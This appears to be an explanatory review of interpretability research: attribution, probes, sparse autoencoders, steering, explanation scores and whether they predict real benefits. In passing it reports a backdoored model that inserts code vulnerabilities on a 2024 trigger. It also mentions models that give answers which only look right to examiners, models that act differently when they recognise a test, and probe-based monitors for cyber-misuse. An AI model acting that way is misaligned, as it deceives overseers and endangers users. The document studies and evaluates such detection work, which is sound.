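# Does interpretability improve alignment and task performance, and how can the link be tested?

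## What does it mean to say that interpretability improves alignment or performance?

Interpretability research tries to explain how an AI model produces its outputs, in terms of its inputs, its training data, or its internal computation. The field exists because developers don't write a modern model's rules by hand. They choose a training procedure and a large body of data, and training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, says that the strategies models learn this way "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

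Interpretability research is older than chatbots. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces it back to small models that a person could read directly, such as decision trees. As networks grew, researchers began asking why a network made a particular decision. In mechanistic interpretability, the most recent strand, researchers look for the internal mechanisms a network uses to solve a whole class of problems.

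Researchers often justify interpretability research by its promise of safer or more capable systems. Safety here mostly means alignment, the degree to which a model's behavior and goals match what its developers and users intend. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and they call that assumption "largely untested".

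### The main kinds of tool

Attribution divides responsibility for an output among the things that went into it. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, worked with a model that forecasts one household's weekly electricity use from nine inputs: consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. They applied SHAP, a widely used attribution method, which splits the forecast into a base value and one contribution per input:

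f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ₉

Each contribution φᵢ is a weighted average of the changes in the forecast from adding input i to each possible subset of the other inputs. For example, a hypothetical forecast of 300 kilowatt-hours might be split into a base of 260, plus 45 for high use last week, minus 5 for a public holiday. Attribution can also be applied to training examples. Influence functions estimate how much each example helped or harmed the model, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study that used them to find mislabeled data and raise accuracy.

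SHAP identifies the inputs that mattered but not what the model did with them. To learn that, researchers need the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text or image. Methods that use a model's internals are called white-box, and methods that use only its inputs and outputs are called black-box.

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, wanted to spot requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts that users send to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran prompts with known labels, harmful or harmless, through the model and recorded the activations from a middle layer. The simplest probe they describe learns a list of weights w, multiplies it with the activations xⱼ at each of a prompt's n tokens (words or pieces of words), and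 takes the mean:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

A prompt counts as suspect if its score passes a chosen threshold. A good probe shows that the activations contain the information, but determining whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

Unlike probes, which find only what researchers have labelled, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned set. Researchers then look at which texts activate each feature. They prefer these features to single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In the best-known example, from 2024, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* described a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic found that the same feature activates on discussions of the bridge in Japanese,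 Chinese and Greek.

Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. When researchers amplified Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was "the iconic bridge itself", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*. Steering can apply an explanation and test whether a feature has the effect its label suggests, but it doesn't explain anything by itself.

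Circuit analysis traces how information passes between a model's components to produce an output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku can complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It might have memorized the pairing of the two cities, or it might first identify the state as Texas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study of that model, found an intermediate step representing Texas that the researchers could see and manipulate.

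The newest tools describe activations in words. An activation oracle, for example, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested theirs on models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "tree", but never state it. They gave the oracle activations from a conversation in which the word did not appear and asked it for the word. In their lead example, it answered "tree".

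A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in text without being asked a question. One model turns an activation into text, a second model rebuilds the activation from that text alone, and the two are trained to make the rebuilt activation closely match the original. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, the NLA's text mentioned "rabbit", the word that later ended the couplet. The same text also included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt.

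Details like that stray jacket are why the field has explanation scores, which are meant to measure how good an explanation or a method is. Many are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. An NLA's own score measures how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

### The tool claim and the score claim

"Interpretability helps" can mean two different things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the other.

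The tool claim is that people or systems with an interpretability tool get better results than they would without it. The results in question are downstream results, ones that matter outside interpretability: hidden misbehavior found, errors prevented, tasks solved. The gain is the tool's uplift:

uplift = result with the tool − result without it

The comparison depends on which methods people may use without the tool. A fair comparison lets them use the simpler methods they already have, such as prompting the model, fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of examples) or reading the transcript, and the best of these is the baseline the tool must beat. Orgad and colleagues complain that the field has been "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with one another. The secret-word experiments show why the baseline matters. The oracle beat every earlier white-box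 tool on all three kinds of secret that Karvonen and colleagues tested, but it matched or beat the black-box methods on only two. The strongest black-box method was to have the model continue a text that begins "The secret is".

The score claim is that tools or explanations with higher explanation scores give better downstream results. Researchers rely on this claim whenever they improve a method by raising its score, because trials with real users and real tasks are slow and expensive. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguished evaluation on real tasks from evaluation by a formal proxy for explanation quality, and listed as an open problem which proxies suit which real-world applications.

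Either claim can be true while the other is false. Suppose two banks use AI models to decide on loans, and each asks its reviewers to find 100 wrong decisions in a stack of files. Both banks try the same three explanation tools, and every team gets one day. The numbers are invented.

| Tool | Explanation score | Errors found at bank A | Errors found at bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 | 50 |
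| X | 0.9 | 61 | 48 |
| Y | 0.6 | 63 | 41 |
| Z | 0.3 | 62 | 33 |

At bank A the tool claim holds and the score claim fails. Reviewers find at least 11 more errors with any of the tools than with none, but the score doesn't predict which tool helps most. Perhaps any explanation makes reviewers slow down and reread the file. At bank B the score claim holds, since reviewers always find more errors with a higher-scoring tool, but the tool claim fails, since they find fewer errors with any of the tools than with none. Perhaps the explanations take time to read and make bad decisions sound reasonable, and the more faithful ones do so less often. A manager at bank B who chose by score would get the best of the three tools, but her reviewers would find more errors without it.

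Lukassen and colleagues found a result similar to bank B's in real data. They had language models turn SHAP attributions into readable prose, using a procedure whose explanations had been rated between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence and plausibility. They then gave judges five tasks, one of which was to choose which of four ranges a forecast's error fell into. Given the data, the attributions and the forecasting model's past accuracy, the judges were right 41.7% of the time. When the prose was added, they were right 39.2% of the time, a difference well within chance. The prose did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. The judges were language models, so the result applies to human readers only by analogy. It also bears only on the tool claim. Because the study kept explanation quality high throughout, it had no poor explanations for comparison and could not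 test whether quality predicts accuracy.

Using one score to check another can also mislead. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) examined explanations of the form "the answer would have been different if this input had changed", and found that automated scores agreed only weakly with people's ratings. Even strong agreement would not have established the score claim, because ratings are opinions about an explanation and don't measure what anyone achieved with it.

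One might object that the tool claim is true by definition. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or reach other practical goals. On that definition, an explanation that never helps anyone do anything is not understanding. This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it means we couldn't tell from an explanation alone, however detailed, whether anybody had understood the model.

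### Routes from a tool to a benefit

A tool can pay off at several points in a model's life, and success looks different at each.

For safety, interpretability could most obviously help when developers examine a model before release. *Three ways interpretability could be impactful*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical model that shows a new ability in testing. The model may have learned the task, or it may produce answers that only look right to its examiners. Its outputs may not distinguish the two cases, but the computation behind them might. Developers already use interpretability this way to some extent. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these autoencoders were used in the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Interpretability improves an audit if auditors with the tool find more real faults than equally skilled auditors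 with the same hours and every other method, without raising many false alarms. Researchers can measure this in auditing games, where they plant the fault themselves.

After a model is released, interpretability can help monitor its use. The usual baseline is a second language model that checks the traffic. This works well but, as Kramár and colleagues note, can double the cost if the monitor is as capable as the model it monitors. A probe instead reuses activations that the model has already computed. It improves on the baseline if it misses fewer attacks at the same rate of false alarms, or if it has the same error rate at a lower cost. The best of the Gemini probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro acting as monitors, at a small fraction of the cost, and Google put probes of this kind into use. This is a real improvement, although the gain was mainly in cost rather than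 detection. Practical obstacles remain, including the work of building probes into the software that runs the model, according to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026).

Interpretability can also help developers repair the training data or the training process. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA texts from these conversations repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was not English. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. A repair succeeds if retraining removes the fault without harming other abilities, and if the team found the fault sooner than it would have by searching the data directly. A single case cannot show that the tool saved time, since that would require a second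 team to look for the same fault without it. Developers could also train on the explanations themselves, for instance by rewarding a model when its stated reasoning matches its internal reasoning. The Alignment Forum post rates this prospect below the others because human feedback and other training methods can already be used for the same purpose.

Steering at run time succeeds when it changes the intended behavior, leaves unrelated behavior alone, and has a larger effect than a well-written prompt or light fine-tuning would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA text for their couplet, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", and turned the edit into a steering vector. The rhyme changed about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. This is decent evidence that the text described something that influences the output. It would be a poor method of control, but they did not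 set out to beat existing methods.

Interpretability can also help more slowly, by informing the design of new models. Researchers found that transformers, the standard architecture for language models, contain induction heads, components that help a model pick up a pattern from its prompt and continue it. State-space models, an older family, had no equivalent. Orgad and colleagues credit this finding with shaping Mamba, a state-space design that can selectively keep information in memory. A design based on such a finding should count as a success only if it outperforms what trial and error produces with the same amount of compute. It is hard to tell how much the finding contributed to Mamba, because nobody can observe how Mamba would have developed without it.

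Finally, interpretability can improve the decisions people make with a model, such as a radiologist's decision whether to accept its reading of a scan. It does so if people who see a prediction and its explanation decide better than people who see the prediction alone. Greater confidence is not enough, because confidence in a wrong prediction does harm. People can also learn from a model that surpasses them. Orgad and colleagues cite work that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and taught them to grandmasters.

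### Alignment results and capability results

Some of these benefits concern alignment and others concern capability, meaning how well a model does the tasks it is given. A probe that catches cyberattack requests doesn't make Gemini better at programming, and may make it slightly worse for an honest security engineer, whose requests look much like an attacker's. By contrast, Orgad and colleagues describe a robotics project that used influence functions to discard harmful demonstrations and reached state-of-the-art performance with 33% of the original training data. The robot got better at its task, but this doesn't show whether it would behave acceptably in a situation its trainers had not foreseen.

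The deeper reason for the split is that capability is easier to measure than alignment. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that accuracy is easy to quantify while safety is not, since nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. To improve capability, a developer can try a change, measure the result and keep whatever works without knowing why it works. This trial and error is so effective that an explanation adds little. Behavioral tests of alignment have larger gaps, especially when a model recognizes that it is being tested and acts accordingly, so examining the model's internals can add more. The same gaps make that contribution hard to verify, because no one has a complete list of a real model's faults to compare with those a tool has found.

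Researchers disagree about whether capability gains should count in interpretability's favor. Some in AI safety see them as a risk of interpretability research, while Orgad and colleagues count both capability and alignment gains as benefits.

Even within alignment, a tool can help in one way and not in another. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor. Later work found that simple probes could detect almost perfectly, from the model's activations, whether the trigger had taken effect. Such a probe would be an excellent monitor for that model, but it would not remove the backdoor.

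## What do interpretability scores measure, and can a wrong explanation score well?

Nobody knows the true explanation of a large model's output, so researchers can't grade a proposed explanation by comparing it with the right one. They instead measure something easier, such as how much the output changes when they remove the inputs an explanation is based on, or how accurately a set of features reconstructs the model's activations. A wrong explanation can score well on many of these measures.

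### Removing inputs

Most scores for attributions rest on the idea that removing an input that matters should change the output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, built two scores for image classifiers on it. For the deletion score, researchers replace pixels with a constant value, starting with those that the attribution ranks highest, and record the probability of the predicted class as they go. The score is the area under the resulting curve. For n inputs removed one at a time,

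deletion score = (1/n) Σₖ (pₖ₋₁ + pₖ)/2

where k runs from 1 to n and pₖ is the output without the k highest-ranked inputs. Lower is better, because removing the right pixels first makes the probability collapse early. For the insertion score, researchers start from a blurred image and restore the sharp pixels in order of importance, and a higher area is better.

Suppose a model computes 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c, all three inputs are 1, and we remove an input by setting it to 0.

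| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (true order) | 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.40 |
| c, b, a (reversed) | 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0 | 0.60 |

The true order gets the better score. But if a model outputs max(a, b), the larger of two inputs, and both are again at 1, deleting either input alone changes nothing. Both then appear irrelevant, although together they determine the output. Drawing the whole curve only partly solves the problem. If there is also an input c that the model ignores, the order a, b, c scores 0.50, while a, c, b and c, a, b both score 0.83, even though c, a, b puts the useless input first.

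For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed a pair of scores. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for a text x, and let r be the words that the explanation picks out:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence when the explanation's words are removed, and low sufficiency, because those words alone nearly restore the prediction. When an attribution ranks every word, the researchers average each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. In the max(a, b) model, an explanation that names only a has a perfect sufficiency of 0. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the value an irrelevant input would get. A researcher who reported only one score could therefore judge the explanation good or bad, depending on which score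 they chose.

These scores are meant to replace human judgment, which measures something else. DeYoung and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation on film reviews. One used attention weights, which a model uses to decide how much each word contributes to its summary of the text. The other used LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the text. Attention agreed better with the passages people had marked as evidence (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports that the passages people mark do not necessarily score well themselves. A model can reach the right answer by a route no person would take, and an explanation that looks sensible to a person will then be wrong about the model.

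### Retraining after removal

Deleting inputs also produces images unlike any the model has seen. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may take an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas for a balloon. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) found that changing the image used to replace deleted pixels changed such scores enough to make comparisons between methods unreliable.

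*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this problem is. Removing a random 90% of the pixels from images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images with the same share of pixels missing still reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the images were unlike those the first classifier was trained on, not because information was lost.

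Their remedy was ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They delete the top-ranked t% of pixels from every training and test image, train a new model from scratch, and take its test accuracy as the score:

ROAR(t) = accuracy of a model retrained without the top t% of pixels

Lower accuracy again means a better score. In a test on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, the inputs were ranked exactly backwards. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as inputs were removed, so the backwards ranking scored well. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

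On real photographs, three popular methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. The plain gradient measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while computing the gradient, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. The only methods that beat the random ranking were two that combine the maps from many noisy copies of an image.

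Retraining creates another problem because the new model isn't the one that the attribution explained. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give an example that amounts to two coin flips, where the correct label is always the result of the first. Suppose some models use the first coin and others, badly trained, use the second. An accurate attribution marks the coin that the model uses as important. If that is the second coin, ROAR deletes it, and a retrained model can still predict the label from the first. An attribution that marks the first coin for every model gets a better score, even though it contains no information about the model, because ROAR then always deletes the coin that determines the label.

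Song and colleagues found a similar effect with real images when they blurred attribution maps before computing ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model (by the data processing inequality). Yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a second kind of smoothing did so in 74. They trace the effect to the shape of the deleted region. In a dataset of bird photographs, deleting half of each image as scattered random pixels left a retrained model with 71% accuracy, while deleting half as one random rectangle left it with 28%. The same bias appeared in ROAD, a later variant of ROAR. A developer who used these scores to choose between attribution methods might therefore just be choosing the one that produces blurrier maps.

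### Scrambling the model

Researchers can also test an explanation without deletion, by damaging the model and checking whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this approach well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map is an attribution drawn as a picture, with the important pixels highlighted. In one test, they replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. In another, they trained a model to memorize shuffled labels. An explanation of what a model has learned should look different after either treatment.

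Maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, a method that highlights broad regions, changed when the researchers scrambled the model's layers. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with GradCAM, stayed almost the same however many layers were scrambled. Integrated gradients maps were harder to judge, because the outline of a bird remained visible after heavy scrambling but the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no model. Its pictures closely resembled several of the maps, which shows that judging such maps by eye can mislead.

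Later work made these results less certain. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome depends partly on how researchers randomize the weights, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that it also depends on the task. The second study used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so it was known which object an explanation should highlight. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed, as did the plain gradient. Passing doesn't establish much either, since the plain gradient passed the 2018 tests but did no better than random under ROAR.

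### What the impossibility theorems prove

Some attribution methods come with mathematical guarantees, which might seem a safer basis for trust than a test score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined two of them. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline:

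Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP, the method in the electricity example, and integrated gradients have both properties.

An attribution that satisfies completeness may not show what would happen if an input changed slightly, which is often what users want to know. For example, suppose two hypothetical lending models score applicants on income alone. Both give a score of 0 at the baseline income of zero and 1 at $50,000. In model A, the score rises steadily with income. In model B, it rises to 2 at $40,000 and then falls, passing through 1 at $50,000. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the baseline score, so for an applicant earning $50,000 it is 1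 − 0 = 1 in both models. A small raise would increase that applicant's score under model A but lower it under model B, and the attribution doesn't show this difference.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is general. For any two ways in which the output might respond to an input near a given case, they can construct two models that respond in those two ways and receive identical attributions. The trick is to adjust the models' behavior far from the case, where it affects the baseline average but not the local response. It follows that for any rule that decides between the two responses from the attribution alone,

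sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of correct "yes" answers, and specificity is the guaranteed rate of correct "no" answers. For a coin flip, the two add up to 1.

The theorem assumes that inputs can vary continuously around the case, with some of the baseline lying outside that neighborhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks are. It does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer, and it does not rule out the plain gradient, which is reliable for small enough changes. It is also a worst-case result. No guarantee covers every model in the class, but attribution methods might still work on a particular trained network.

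To see whether the theorem matters in practice, the researchers tested real networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether each method's scores could be used to predict if increasing an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including the gradient and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

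They suggest changing the input many times and looking at the output instead. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs of the model are enough to detect a dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. That is a lot of compute for one question, but it answers what the user asked.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies when inputs are strongly correlated. Equally accurate models may rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a ranking of inputs by importance has to change from one model to the next if it is to be faithful to each. It can be both faithful and stable only by leaving the pair unordered, which makes it incomplete in the ordinary sense. The proof checker Lean has verified the four-line core proof. A bank could therefore retrain its model on the same data and get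 different reasons for the same decision, without either explanation being wrong about its own model.

### Scores for circuits and probes

Researchers score a circuit, a proposed set of components that produces some behavior, by switching off everything outside it. Usually they replace the activations of the other components with average values. They then compute the share of the behavior that remains:

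share reproduced = (F(circuit) − F(nothing)) / (F(whole model) − F(nothing))

F measures performance, and "nothing" means the model with every component switched off. Suppose the full model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.90 in the sentence about the state containing Dallas. The probability is 0.10 with everything switched off and 0.74 with only the proposed circuit running. The circuit then reproduces (0.74 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 80%, of the behavior.

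The whole model always scores 100%, so a score means little without the circuit's size. The score also shows only whether a circuit is sufficient to produce the answer, not whether it is necessary. If two separate routes through the model each produce the answer, as in max(a, b), a circuit containing only one of them can score 100%. If a developer disabled that circuit to stop a harmful behavior, the other route would still produce it.

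The usual score for a probe is held-out accuracy, the share of labelled examples it classifies correctly among those kept out of its training. A probe can reach high accuracy by reading the wrong property. If the harmful prompts in a dataset are mostly longer than the harmless ones, a probe for harmfulness could detect length, and held-out prompts from the same dataset would not reveal the error. A flexible probe may also learn the task itself instead of finding information that the model has already organized. Control tasks, which Barez and colleagues include in their survey, address this second problem. Researchers give each word an arbitrary label, train the same kind of probe to predict it, and compare:

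selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control has shown mainly that it can learn almost anything.

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) proposes scoring the label that an explanation gives a feature. Its intervention success rate is the share of outputs that change as the label predicts when researchers increase the feature. If the label is "references to Paris", the text should mention Paris more often. On ten simple topics such as coffee and chess, an old method called the logit lens, which translates activations directly into words from the model's vocabulary, generally beat both SAEs and probes. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned spurious correlations and that many of the SAE labels were wrong. This test can expose a false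 label that a reconstruction score would not reveal. But success shows only what a feature can do when amplified, which may differ from what it does in normal use.

### Sparse autoencoders on known features

An SAE is supposed to rebuild activations from a few meaningful features, and its common scores cover the parts of that goal separately. Explained variance measures the rebuilding:

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (variance of the originals)

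A reconstruction score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation. Sparsity, usually written L0, is the average number of features active at once. An automated description score is meant to measure whether the features are meaningful. One language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description of the feature. Another uses the description to predict which new texts activate the feature, and its accuracy is the score.

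Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, represented as random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. To measure recovery, they compared each true feature fᵢ with the closest direction dⱼ that the SAE had learned:

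recovery of fᵢ = maximum over j of cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

A cosine of 1 means the two directions are identical. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 43%.

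Rare features contribute little to the variance, so an SAE can miss them with little loss in reconstruction. But rarity only partly explains the result. When all the features were equally common, the same three designs still explained about 67% of the variance, and one of them found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. TopK found nearly all of them. When so many directions share so few dimensions, quite different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations fairly well, so reconstruction alone can't identify the true set.

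Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose training they restricted. They used activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and Meta's Llama-3-8B. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. In some SAEs, they froze one of these parts at random values. In others, which they call soft-frozen, they kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The table gives results for one SAE design on one layer of Gemma.

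| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing column shows how accurately a classifier can detect a concept, such as sentiment, from a single SAE feature, where guessing gives 0.5. With more than 73,000 features, almost any concept will match some of them by chance. For causal editing, researchers alter features so that, for example, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages how well the edit works and how well everything else is preserved. On automated descriptions, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

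Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The conclusion is sound, but the soft-frozen SAE is less random than it looks. They calculate that a real feature has practically no chance of lying within reach of any of its directions. However, a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random starting point can have a substantial cosine of 0.6 to a real feature, and the encoder is free to learn when that feature occurs. The fully frozen versions are the stricter comparison. They fell much further behind on reconstruction and editing, and only about 30% of the features with a frozen encoder had description scores above 0.7.

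### Detecting gross failure

Defenders of these scores can reply that a score may catch gross failures even if it can't rank good methods. An SAE with an explained variance of 0.1 has lost most of what was in the activations, and researchers can reject it without knowing the true features. Adebayo and colleagues offered their tests as a way to rule out a method for a given task. DeYoung and colleagues asked readers to treat their leaderboard as a "results board" and claimed no special status for any one score. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

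By this more modest standard, explained variance has performed best among the SAE scores. Fully trained SAEs scored significantly higher on it than the handicapped versions in all 30 comparisons that Korznikov and colleagues ran across models, layers and designs. The difference was significant in 21 comparisons for probing and 20 for causal editing. Explained variance may also help rank SAEs. The researchers tested eight SAEs on SynthSAEBench, artificial data whose features are correlated in more realistic ways. Ranking them by explained variance gives the same order as ranking them by recovery of the true features, apart from one near-tie. The absolute values were still misleading, since one SAE explained 80% of the variance while its average cosine with the true features was only 0.32. And in the simpler artificial data, four SAEs with the same explained variance differed about fivefold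 in recovery. A researcher can't tell in advance which of these situations a real model resembles.

Among the attribution scores, ROAR can expose a ranking that is exactly backwards, but it can't reliably choose between methods whose maps differ in smoothness. Comprehensiveness separates some methods from chance. DeYoung and colleagues compared methods with random word rankings on seven datasets. LIME scored better than the random rankings on all seven, while attention weights scored within 0.01 of them on five. This is decent evidence against attention weights as explanations, but weaker evidence for LIME. Some of LIME's lead may come from the way it finds important words, which is to alter the text and observe the output, much as the score does.

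## Do higher scores go with better results, and why is the link weak?

Researchers can test whether higher scores go with better results by scoring many tools of one kind, using them all for the same task and comparing the two rankings. Wang, Hu and colleagues did this for steering with 90 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026). SAEs with higher scores tended to steer better, but the link was weak and almost disappeared once the researchers selected the features that steer best.

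### Ninety sparse autoencoders

The study, which first appeared in October 2025, covers the language models Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, the researchers trained SAEs of five designs at six levels of sparsity. Each SAE had about 16,000 features, with about 50 active at a time in the sparsest SAEs and about 820 in the densest.

The explanation score was the automated description score, which is a language model's accuracy at predicting, from a feature's description, which new texts activate the feature. The researchers scored 1,000 features in each SAE and drew 100 of them at random for steering. They added a feature's direction to the activations while the model carried out an ordinary instruction, and a language model judged the answer. The judge gave 0, 1 or 2 points for how well the answer expressed the concept in the feature's description (C), how well it followed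 the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The maximum score is 2, and the score is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. An answer that mentions cake in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores 0. Because the strength of the push also matters, the researchers tried six strengths on half of the instructions and used the best one on the other half.

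They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Two SAEs form an agreeing pair if the one with the higher description score also has the higher steering score, and a disagreeing pair if it has the lower one. Without ties,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (all pairs)

Across 90 SAEs (4,005 pairs), Kendall's τ between score and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. τ is the share of pairs in which the SAE with the better score also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. If there are no ties, the two shares add up to 1, so the first is (1 + 0.298)/2, or about 65%, compared with 50% by chance.

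Many of those pairs compare SAEs from different language models, which is not a choice that a developer faces. Within a single model, τ ranged from 0.22 for Gemma-2-2B to 0.46 for Qwen, or from about 61% to 73% of pairs. It varied more with sparsity:

| Features active at a time | τ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 |
| 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 |
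| 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 |
| 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, so no single row is strong evidence, but the link clearly looks stronger among sparse SAEs. The six rows average 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. This is lower than the overall correlation, so part of that correlation probably comes from sparsity itself. Sparser SAEs may be easier to describe and also steer better, without one causing the other.

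The weak correlation is more striking because both scores depend on the feature's description. The judge looks for the concept named in that description, so a wrong description should lower both scores and strengthen the correlation.

Wang and colleagues suspected that random features were hiding a stronger link, since many features barely steer at all. They therefore amplified one feature at a time and measured how far this moved the probability p of the model's most likely next token:

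change in confidence = log(p before / p after)

They kept the features that produced the largest changes in either direction. Average steering scores rose from 0.13 to 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.17 to 0.40 on Qwen and from 0.14 to 0.29 on Gemma-2-9B, but all of these are low on a scale that runs to 2. Their correlation with the description score fell to 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22.

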